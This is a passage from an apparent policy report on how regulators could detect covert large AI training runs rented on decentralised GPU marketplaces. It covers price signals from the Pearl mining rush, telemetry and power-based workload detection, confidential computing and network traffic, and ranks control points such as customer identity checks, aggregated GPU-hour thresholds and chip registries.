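Across the marketplaces as a whole, investigators lose more information than they gain when customers pay in tokens. Akash is open to inspection because its leases are public, but io.net, Aethir and Vast.ai don't appear to have public leases. When customers of those three pay in cryptocurrency, an investigator loses the bank's record of the payer and gains only a public record of a deposit, which isn't linked to any hardware. io.net and Aethir account for almost 90% of the GPUs in the high supply estimate, so most of the hardware that could support a large covert run is not in the public record.

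Akash's records may also become harder to use. The network pays about 100 validators to run its current blockchain, and it plans to move to Solana partly to end that expense. If the marketplace moves, the validators will have little reason to preserve years of old lease records. An authority that may want those records as evidence should keep its own copy. Before token holders vote on the Solana version, the authority should also check which fields that version would make public.

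## Signs of a large run outside the payment record

Even if a renter's payments reveal nothing, a large run may raise GPU prices and the share of GPUs in use, and each provider can monitor its own hardware while the renter's program runs on it. In May 2026, a new cryptocurrency called Pearl accidentally demonstrated the effect of demand on the Vast.ai market.

### The Pearl mining rush

Pearl pays miners in its token, PRL, for doing the same kind of arithmetic on GPUs that AI training uses. Many miners rented their GPUs. *Pearl (PRL)* (Philpot, 2026) describes them renting gaming cards on marketplaces for well under a dollar an hour and keeping the difference between the rent and the value of the tokens.

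The most widely used mining program came out on 15 May. Basu's June 2026 study found that the share of Vast.ai's budget GPUs in use rose from 57% before the rush to 94% after it, and their prices rose by an average of 38%. The RTX 3090, an older gaming card, had cost about 15 cents an hour for the previous six months.

To separate Pearl's effect from the general growth in AI demand, Basu compared the budget cards with H100s and H200s, whose prices rose by 15% over the same period. The study attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to Pearl. This assumes that both groups' prices would have risen by the same percentage without Pearl, which may not be true. Data-centre GPUs were scarce in 2026, and their prices could jump without any mining. The investor Tunguz reported that the B200 went from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks that spring. Miners also used some data-centre GPUs. Philpot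 mentions an official Pearl pool (a group of miners who share their rewards) that accepted only H100s and H200s. Pearl may therefore have caused part of the 15% rise, in which case 23 points is too low.

The timing is better evidence. Basu reports that use of the RTX 3090 had reached 77% before the mining program came out, and attributes this to people who began mining when Pearl launched in March. But Philpot dates the launch to 27 April, so some of the early rise may have happened before Pearl could be mined. The jump to over 95% within days of 15 May is much harder to explain without Pearl. The size of the price rise is less certain, since Basu gives the RTX 3090's increase as 31% in one place and 90% in another.

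### How much hardware the tokens attracted

Basu estimates that Pearl's network had the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs and drew 112 megawatts. Both figures are calculated from the network's total mining speed of 24 million terahashes a second, not measured directly. They imply a network of RTX 3090s, each mining at 75 terahashes a second and drawing 350 watts. An H100 mines at 500 to 700 terahashes a second, so about 40,000 H100s could have produced the same total.

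The study also looked at 8,012 workers (machines connected to a pool) in a pool with about 21% of the network's speed. These workers belonged to the pool's 15 most active miners and made up only about 5% of the whole network. They averaged roughly 150 terahashes a second, judging by the midpoints of Basu's speed bands. If the other machines were similar, the whole network had about 160,000 machines, half the headline figure.

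Very little of this hardware came from Vast.ai. Basu puts the site's supply at about 2,000 budget machines, so a 37-percentage-point rise in use means about 740 more were rented. Even at four GPUs per machine, the average across Vast.ai, that is about 3,000 GPUs, or 1% to 2% of Pearl's network. A small part of the mining rush apparently raised Vast.ai's budget prices by more than a third.

At $0.76 per PRL, Pearl paid miners about $1.6 million a day, three and a half times the combined daily revenue of Akash, Vast.ai, io.net, Aethir and Render. At that rate, 38 days of rewards would total $61 million, the estimated cost of a 10^25 FLOP run on the marketplaces. But PRL traded only on minor exchanges with few buyers, so miners who tried to sell that much would have driven down the price and received less than $61 million.

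Pearl shows that token rewards can gather consumer hardware within weeks, but it's much weaker evidence that a network gathered this way could support a training run. Roughly 78% of the workers in Basu's sample were slower than an RTX 4090, and the mining program needed less than four gigabytes of GPU memory. Miners also have little reason to stay once rewards fall. According to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026), the estimated daily income from an RTX 5090 soon dropped from $33.80 to $17.19. A network built for training could set stricter entry requirements, as Covenant-72B did by asking for eight B200s, but far fewer people could then join.

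Pearl's miners were also unreliable sources on what their GPUs were doing, so an investigator who asks GPU owners what their machines compute may get an honest but wrong answer. Pearl's backers promoted the mining as useful AI work, and one miner who believed this moved five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl. Basu found no sign of AI code in the main mining program. The network checks that the multiplication is correct but not its purpose, and a pool accepted 44 results that Basu's own program had produced from random numbers.

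### Prices as a warning

Vast.ai publishes its price history, so officials can watch for sudden demand without asking permission. In the high supply estimate, one renter takes a third of Vast.ai's data-centre GPUs, about 670 H100-equivalents. Pearl's miners took a similar share of the budget machines. Renting all 670 at once would probably cause a visible jump in prices, but renting them gradually might not. A smaller job could go unnoticed even if its GPUs were all rented at once. The 29 H100s needed to reach the draft treaty's limit on further training in 100 days are about 1.5% of Vast.ai's estimated data-centre supply.

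False alarms would be common. Tunguz links the B200's price jumps to the release of new AI models, which create a lot of legitimate demand.

A price rise also doesn't show whether one customer or many caused it. Basu could trace the May jump to Pearl because the mining program was public, the pool published data on its workers, and miners posted videos about their profits. A covert run would leave no such evidence. A mining rush might also help hide it, since analysts would probably attribute any extra demand to the miners.

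### What a provider can see

The machine's owner can see much more. Vast.ai runs each customer's software in a container, a compartment that shares the provider's operating system. Its *Security FAQ* explains how containers keep customers apart, but on protection from providers it says mainly that security varies between data centres and individual owners. On an ordinary container system, an administrator can usually list a customer's programs, open the files and read the memory. Akash had a similar weakness. In *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash*, Osuri concedes that renters used to rely on a provider's reputation, audits and the assumption that the operator had no time or reason to look.

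Providers can learn about a customer's workload without reading the customer's files. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) draws on interviews with six commercial providers, which often already recorded how customers used their hardware to improve their services. Even simple readings can rule out some explanations. Basu's mining program kept the GPU at 95% to 100% activity but left its memory almost empty. A data-centre GPU whose memory stays nearly full for weeks is probably not mining Pearl.

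In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine kinds of Nvidia GPU. Once a second, they logged nine measurements that the GPU reports about itself, including power, temperature and memory use, without looking at any code or data. Their software correctly distinguished training from other work 98.2% of the time. This works partly because training involves calculating corrections to the model, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model on the same text, and that arithmetic uses energy.

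Researchers disguised training in 20 ways to test software designed to detect it. The software averaged 92.2% on disguises it had not seen, but only 43% on the hardest, which the researchers had designed knowing how an earlier version worked. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several GPUs together, which is how a rented eight-GPU server would normally train.

These results assume that nobody has falsified the readings. That's reasonable on a marketplace if the provider takes the readings, because a renter inside a container controls its own software but not the machine. If the provider may be helping the renter, the readings are much less reliable. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores tests for that situation, which measure a GPU's timing and memory instead of relying on the GPU's own reports.

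Even untampered readings would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of Vast.ai's 5,000 machines belonged to a covert run and nobody else was training. At the study's error rates, one check of every machine would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 150. Repeated checks would clear some of the 150. In reality, though, many other customers would be training lawfully, and the software would flag them too because it cannot distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one. It would also miss the machines that generate answers for reinforcement learning, because that work is inference.

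### Measuring power from outside

A sensor on the power cable can help identify a GPU's workload without relying on the GPU's own reports. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cable of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Software used these recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. The most recognisable moment was the brief dip in power draw when the GPU updated the model's parameters.

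Disguises had less effect here. Software trained on other disguises still detected at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises tested. Under the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an added rule that looks for the dip. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. If a marketplace run slowed by the same amount, the $6.1 million bill for 10^24 FLOP would rise to between $8.5 million and $20 million.

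This method requires someone to install a probe on each machine and make sure nobody tampers with it. That might be practical in a few large data centres, but Vast.ai has more than 1,000 providers, some of whom run their machines at home. Gargiulo and Kulp tested the method on only one GPU.

Measuring a whole building's power use is easier, but it is better suited to finding a run concentrated at one site. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites research in which training left only about 3% of a data centre's power capacity spare, against 21% for inference, because the GPUs in a training run reach peak power at the same time. A run spread over a hundred buildings would have only a few GPUs in each, too few to stand out on a large site's electricity meter.

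### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing hides much of the renter's activity from the provider. Akash completed its specification for the service on 17 July 2026, according to its list of proposals. The renter's software runs in its own virtual machine. Osuri explains that the system encrypts memory and data travelling to the GPU, and turns off the GPU's performance counters, which could leak information.

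| What a provider might check | Ordinary container | Confidential computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs, files and data in memory | An administrator can usually read them | Hidden |
| GPU activity and memory use | Readable | Probably hidden, at least in detail |
| Power draw | Measurable | Still measurable from outside |
| Amount, timing and destination of internet traffic | Visible | Still visible |
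| Hardware and length of the lease | Known | Known |

Gargiulo and Kulp did not test their method on machines that use confidential computing, so it is uncertain how well it would work on them. However, the encryption does not cover the power cable, and the GPU still has to do the same arithmetic.

For now, Akash's memory encryption service is of limited use to a covert renter. Osuri warns that few providers offer it and that some requests may get no bids. Renters who ask for encryption also need attestation, a signed report from the hardware, to prove that the provider has switched it on. Otherwise, the provider could be reading their memory without their knowledge. In the summer of 2026, Akash was still working to make attestation a routine part of renting.

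Large models are harder to run confidentially because they need several GPUs, and one of NVIDIA's confidential modes allows only one GPU per virtual machine. On the H100 generation, data also travels unencrypted over the fast links between GPUs, although reading it would probably take special equipment. Newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, encrypt those links.

The slowdown from confidential mode is unlikely to deter anyone. NVIDIA measured a slowdown of about 4% when running a large model on its B300 chips, though training might slow down more. Osuri notes that on H100s, confidential mode limits transfers between the processor and the GPU to about four gigabytes a second. At that rate, moving a full 32-bit copy of a 72-billion-parameter model takes 72 seconds, which is tolerable if the groups exchange updates at least 20 minutes apart.

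### Network traffic

Under confidential computing, a provider can still see at least the general pattern of internet traffic. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, point out that an ordinary training job doesn't need to exchange data with the outside world, so one that does so at regular intervals is suspicious. Each server in Covenant-72B, for example, had to download about 37 gigabytes every 21 minutes, or 2.5 terabytes a day. A provider who saw that much traffic alongside a GPU running at full capacity would have good reason to ask whether the server was part of a larger run.

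Internet companies are less able to detect a large run because they see encrypted traffic but not GPU activity. In Rahman's simulations, a run of more than 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 megabits a second at each site. The average American home connection can download at 310 megabits a second and upload at 57. Rahman rates traffic monitoring by internet companies as very ineffective against both private groups and states, which seems right when the companies are searching without a suspect.

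*Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that data volumes and internet addresses might reveal a run split among cloud companies, but predicts that this will be hard unless the companies share information. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, and organisers can vary the timing to make the traffic pattern less regular. The addresses may be more useful, because if every server in a run contacts the same coordinating computer, that computer's address appears in each provider's records. Somebody would still have to compare the records to notice the match.

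Seferis and Fist are more optimistic about finding split runs. Their method adds up each customer's jobs across different cloud companies and looks for jobs that exchange large amounts of data. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host such work, that these companies identify their customers, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. These assumptions may hold for the largest clouds, but all three fail for open marketplaces. Their suggested threshold for examining a single job, 10^24 FLOP, is also too high. An eight-H100 server running for 100 days performs about a thirty-sixth of that.

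### People who might talk

MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, expects insiders to expose many secret runs. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a network of tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and argues that nobody could count on all the technicians to keep quiet. Rahman likewise rates whistleblower schemes as highly effective against private groups, though not against states.

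This argument is much weaker for smaller runs and for rented machines. Rahman estimates that someone with about two years could reach 10^24 FLOP with two sites of 16 H100s each, and 10^25 with 34 sites. Only a run of 10^26 would need thousands of sites. A renter doesn't have to send technicians anywhere, because the providers maintain their own machines without knowing what they are used for. Perhaps only a handful of engineers would know the purpose, however many machines they rented.

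Providers could still expose a run by accident. A 10^24 FLOP run at the lower efficiency would fill about 109 eight-GPU servers for 100 days. If each server had a different owner, and each owner had a 1% chance of looking inside, recognising the work and reporting it, there would be about a two-thirds chance of at least one report. The 1% is a guess, and confidential computing would lower it. The chance of a report would also be lower with fewer owners, such as three if the renter found all 109 servers in three data centres.

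## Choosing where to place controls

A provider who notices a suspicious run has no specialist authority to report it to, and usually nobody is legally required to know who the renter is. Regulators could act at five points: the exchanges and stablecoin issuers, the companies that run marketplaces, the providers, the largest renters, and the chips.

The table compares these points for one training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and assumes a third of a data centre's efficiency. On the high supply estimate, the run would use all 5,800 available H100-equivalents for 150 days and cost about $61 million.

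| Control point | Possible duty | Who could be compelled | What it would catch in this run | Cost to lawful users | Where activity might move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchanges and stablecoin issuers | Report large payments to GPU marketplaces | Licensed firms | The money, but not the hardware | Low, since most already identify customers | Lax exchanges and private token sales |
| Marketplace companies | Identify large customers and count their GPU-hours | io.net, Aethir, Vast.ai and the operator of Akash's Console | Up to 99% of the hardware | Checks on a few hundred large customers at most | Akash's wallet route, or companies abroad |
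| Providers | Identify renters or keep lease records | Data centres, and hobbyists only in theory | A few servers at a time | High if every owner collects documents | Smaller owners |
| Large renters | Declare large projects | Companies with a legal presence | Little in advance, but hiding the run becomes an offence | One form per project | Front companies abroad |
| Chips | Record each chip's owner and location | Nvidia, server makers, distributors and owners | Where the GPUs are, but not who rents them | Low for renters, with some security risk | Older or smuggled chips |

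### Identity checks for computing customers

In 2023, Egan and Heim worked out what a computing provider would have to do to adopt identity checks from banking, as Microsoft had already suggested. Under their plan, a customer who wanted more than a set amount of computing would name its directors and ultimate owners, prove that it was a registered company and explain the purpose of the work. The provider would also look into anyone the customer sublet to. It would count chip-hours, as it already does for billing, and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

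Egan and Heim had large clouds such as Microsoft's and Amazon's in mind, and suggested an initial threshold of roughly the computing used to train GPT-4, an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A 10^25 FLOP run uses half that amount, so it would reach only the first warning, on its last day. The whole project might still cross the threshold, because they note that development can take two to four times as much computing as the final run.

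*Governing Through the Cloud*, a later paper, builds on this idea and argues that computing providers should have legal obligations of their own. In January 2026 the US government made a version of this a licence condition for some chip exports to China. The final recipient must use "rigorous" identity checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Tying the duty to the sale of the chip is a useful model because it can reach a provider in a country with no identity rule for computing.

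The main weakness of customer checks is compute structuring, in which a customer splits a training run among several providers. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on identity checks was too slow to deal with it. They distinguish distributed training, which one organisation coordinates, from decentralised training, in which a community supplies the computers and nobody is in charge. A covert renter is doing distributed training even if many strangers own the machines, so there is a customer to identify. Reward-funded networks are closer to decentralised training, so customer checks would do little there.

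Heim and another researcher, Konstantin Pilz, think fears about split training are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre hardware to train frontier models, and that a government programme for sharing data among cloud companies could detect a split run. Their argument is persuasive for the very largest models, but a 10^25 run needs far less hardware, and the hardware on the marketplaces belongs to more than a thousand owners. However, customers rent nearly all of it through io.net, Aethir and Vast.ai, so a regulator would still have a short list of companies to watch.

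Rahman argues that distributed training could undercut rules based on cluster size, and that chip registries, whistleblower schemes and financial intelligence would help restore oversight.

### A threshold added up across providers

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes auditing how much computing cloud companies supply to each customer. It suggests a threshold in GPU-hours per quarter, without specifying a number, and a data-sharing platform modelled on finance.

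Suppose the threshold is 100,000 H100-hours a quarter, totaled across all of a customer's providers. That equals 46 H100s running continuously for the quarter, which would cost about $295,000. Other chips would need weights, so that an hour on a B200 counted as 2.3 H100-hours.

Revenue gives an upper limit on how many customers this would affect. The five marketplaces together take in about $42 million a quarter. If all of it came from customers spending exactly $295,000, the threshold at $2.95 per H100-hour, there would be about 140 of them. At $1.50 per H100-hour, there would be about 280. The real number must be lower, because part of the revenue comes from small customers. About three quarters of the 140 would be Aethir's. Akash's renters together used an average of 84 GPUs in early 2026, enough for at most one customer above the threshold.

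The next table compares lower and higher thresholds. Its last two columns assume steady use just below the threshold at data-centre efficiency. At the lower efficiency, the times would roughly triple.

| H100-hours per quarter | H100s in constant use | Most customers affected | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1,400 | 17 years | 170 years |
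| 100,000 | 46 | 140 | 21 months | 17 years |
| 1,000,000 | 460 | 14 | 2 months | 21 months |

The middle threshold is suitable for controlling runs of 10^25 FLOP. A renter who stayed below it would need 17 years to complete one, and a renter using all 5,800 GPUs would cross the threshold in 17 hours. The threshold is less suitable for enforcing the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a renter could reach that limit in under two years without crossing the threshold.

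Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers should use either far less than the threshold or far more, but they based this prediction on frontier-scale training. With a threshold of 46 H100s, many ordinary AI start-ups might be near it, particularly if the rule also covered large clouds. The rule would have to cover them eventually, or renters could move there.

Sharing data is the hard part. Suppose a renter holds 40 H100s for a full quarter on each of Vast.ai, io.net and Aethir. Each company counts 86,400 hours, which is below the threshold, but the total is 259,200. The three companies and the operator of Akash's Console would have to send their customer totals to a clearing house to find this. The clearing house could get Akash's wallet leases from the public ledger without anyone's help.

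The clearing house can total a customer's usage only if it can tell which accounts belong to that customer. Email addresses are not enough, because anyone can create another. The companies would therefore have to check identities at a threshold well below 100,000 GPU-hours. If they set it at 10,000, up to 1,400 customers would have to show documents, but a renter who wanted 5,800 H100s for a quarter without any check would have to pose as about 1,250 different customers. On Akash, identity checks at the Console would not cover people who use wallets directly, so analysts would still have to link those wallets to customers and would make some errors.

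Resellers complicate the count because they can exceed the threshold even if none of their customers do. Axe Compute's agreements, equivalent to about 570 H100s, come to 1.2 million H100-hours a quarter, which is far over the threshold. It would therefore have to report its customers' totals separately.

US competition law may limit what rival companies can tell each other about customers. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on this, and mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. A government clearing house would avoid showing rivals each other's customer lists, but it would put a lot of commercially sensitive information in one place.

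The November 2026 export rule already adds up computing across linked data centres, though probably not across unrelated owners. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Companies would probably reorganise to avoid a new customer threshold too.

### What exchanges, providers and renters could add

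Exchanges and stablecoin issuers could report large payments to marketplaces if someone gave them an up-to-date list of the marketplaces' addresses. The $61 million run would cost about $407,000 a day, nearly as much as the $458,000 that all customers of the five marketplaces now spend, so anyone watching the combined payments would probably notice. But a single exchange might see only part of the money, and could not tell a renter buying AKT from an investor. The issuer of a stablecoin such as USDC can also freeze coins at a particular address, which could stop a renter from paying io.net. No company can do this to AKT on its original blockchain.

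US bank reporting suggests that a duty to report achieves little without penalties. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also made customers more evasive. Financial-crime compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Most of that spending had nothing to do with computing, but its size is a reason to avoid making every exchange judge what its customers do with GPUs.

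Providers know the hardware, but each sees only a small part of a run split among many of them. If 5,800 GPUs sat in eight-GPU servers with different owners, a duty on providers would create 725 records, none of them remarkable. Limiting the duty to larger sites would still leave many to supervise. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 facilities above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. Requiring providers only to keep lease records and produce them on request would cost them much less than identity checks, and the records would help an investigator who had already found part of a run.

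A covert developer would ignore a duty to declare large projects, but prosecutors could then charge the developer with failing to declare the run, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. US law similarly makes structuring bank payments an offence in itself. Declarations from lawful customers would also help the clearing house explain most of the large totals it found.

### Registries and location checks for chips

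A chip registry would record who owns each data-centre GPU and who buys it next. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that sales records and similar information can trace most chips to their owners, but may not show which building the chips are in. Finding deliberately hidden facilities becomes intractable as the size threshold falls.

Location checks would supply some of the missing information. In a delay-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, allowing for the return trip. A slow reply is weak evidence of distance, because the network may have caused the delay.

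Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly effective, and rate identity checks and audits of the computing supplied moderately effective. But they rated these methods for enforcing export controls, where a chip may have been moved to a forbidden country. In a covert rental, the GPUs can stay in their declared buildings under their registered owners throughout the run, so they would pass every location check.

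A registry would still help find the marketplaces' real supply. It would also make it harder for a developer who met resistance on the marketplaces to buy chips secretly instead. Inspectors would need to test the hardware as well as read its labels. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging a scheme to smuggle servers to China and show inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers.

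The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. The options in the draft are inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026, Congress was considering including the bill in the annual defence act, with the final text expected in December. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a self-described non-lawyer, reasonably objects that owners could predict "periodic" audits and move equipment beforehand.

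The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia, a member of the association, has not confirmed this. Its public objection is that foreign customers would lose trust in its products, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

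The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the more serious objection that attackers could use the location mechanism to get in. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption device with a deliberate access route, in which a researcher found a major flaw. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill does not require back doors, and quotes a clause that rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch. This answers the fear of remote shutdown, but the location mechanism could still have a security flaw even if nobody intended it as a back door.

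### Several layers, and rewards for people who report

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six largely independent ways to check compliance, so that if one fails, another may still expose a violation. One relies on security features built into chips. Two would use separate devices, one to record data passing between chips and the other to measure signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work.

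The proposal covers thousands of high-end chips used for several months. A 10^25 FLOP run on the marketplaces would fall in that range, but a 10^24 FLOP run would usually be too small, since it could take as few as 290 H100s for 100 days. Inspectors would also have to fit devices at hundreds of sites, some of them homes. Baker and colleagues say that governments could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve several remaining problems, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation.

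Whistleblower programmes are therefore the layer best suited to marketplaces for now, although Baker and colleagues caution that their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A covert renter may need only a few engineers, but providers owe the renter no loyalty, and a reward might persuade one to report a server that ran at full load for months while exchanging terabytes of data.

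*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, May 2026) reports that the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which, if enacted, would create incentives for reporting illegal exports to BIS. A provider who suspected an undeclared training run by an American customer would have no illegal export to report, so Congress would need to widen the programme to cover such cases.

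### Objections and replies

Privacy is the most common objection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that identity checks for cloud customers have been criticized as incompatible with other rules, including privacy rules, and cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Egan and Heim point out that counting chip-hours does not require access to a customer's code or data. However, somebody must also store the identity documents. Four marketplace companies holding documents for up to 1,400 customers would create much less risk than a thousand small providers holding copies.

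A threshold can also affect more customers over time, because ordinary businesses will rent more computing as AI use grows. A limit that affects 140 customers now could affect thousands in a few years. Egan and Heim recommend regular reviews, which could raise the threshold, though they also expect that better training methods may justify lowering it.

Controls also worry open-source developers, because a few large companies own most of the computing behind advanced AI and pooling other people's GPUs is one of the few ways for outsiders to compete. Kryś and colleagues accept that decentralised training could reduce this concentration of power and let people contribute private data without handing it over. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if models trained this way stay well behind the frontier and defences improve.

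Most volunteers would fall below the 100,000-hour threshold. A Covenant-72B participant with eight B200s would use about 40,000 H100-hours in a quarter. If the law counted all participants together, the project would reach roughly 670,000 H100-hours and its organisers would have to declare it. Declaring would be a small burden for a project that published its work anyway. A project with no identifiable organiser could not comply, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that should make it illegal.

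Marketplaces could object to the cost. Assuming each of the 140 checks costs $5,000, the total would be $700,000, or about 0.4% of the five marketplaces' yearly revenue. Fixed costs, such as software and legal advice, would fall more heavily on a small service like Akash. Marketplaces could also lose customers to competitors without checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work across others or move it to another country. A lawful business spending $295,000 a quarter probably cares more about price and reliability than about filling in a form. Customers with a reason to avoid the check would be the most likely to leave, and they would need to find another marketplace with enough hardware.

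### An order of priority

For runs of around 10^25 FLOP, the evidence supports this order:

1. **Marketplace companies.** Require io.net, Aethir, Vast.ai and the operator of Akash's Console to identify large customers and report their GPU-hours to a clearing house. Using only the 83 GPUs that Akash might supply in the high case, a renter would need more than nine years to reach 10^25 FLOP, even at data-centre efficiency.
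2. **Rewards for reporting.** Give providers and engineers a place to report undeclared runs, with protection and payment for useful information. This needs no new technology.
3. **Exchanges.** Use their existing customer records to put names to suspicious wallets, and ask them to report only very large payments to known marketplaces.
4. **Declarations by large renters.** Introduce these with the same threshold as the marketplace checks, so that lawful customers deal with one rule.
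5. **A chip registry.** Start with large data centres. Location checks can follow for export control, but they should not take money from the measures above if the concern is covert rental.
6. **Identity checks by every provider.** Leave small owners out unless the other measures fail.

This order depends on companies controlling access to most of the hardware. If several thousand data-centre GPUs became available through a protocol like Akash's, with no company in between, checks on marketplace companies would not cover them. The chip registry and duties on data centres would then matter most. If new training methods made it practical to train large models on gaming PCs, there would be too many owners to supervise, so it would be better to start with the exchanges where they sell their tokens.

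The order would also change if governments adopted the draft treaty. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP would require a threshold closer to 10,000 H100-hours, and its rule on clusters larger than 16 H100s would make the registry urgent. But if an independent count showed that io.net and Aethir have few idle data-centre GPUs, a 10^25 FLOP run on the marketplaces would be impractical, and regulators should instead begin with ordinary cloud companies and the front companies that might rent from them.
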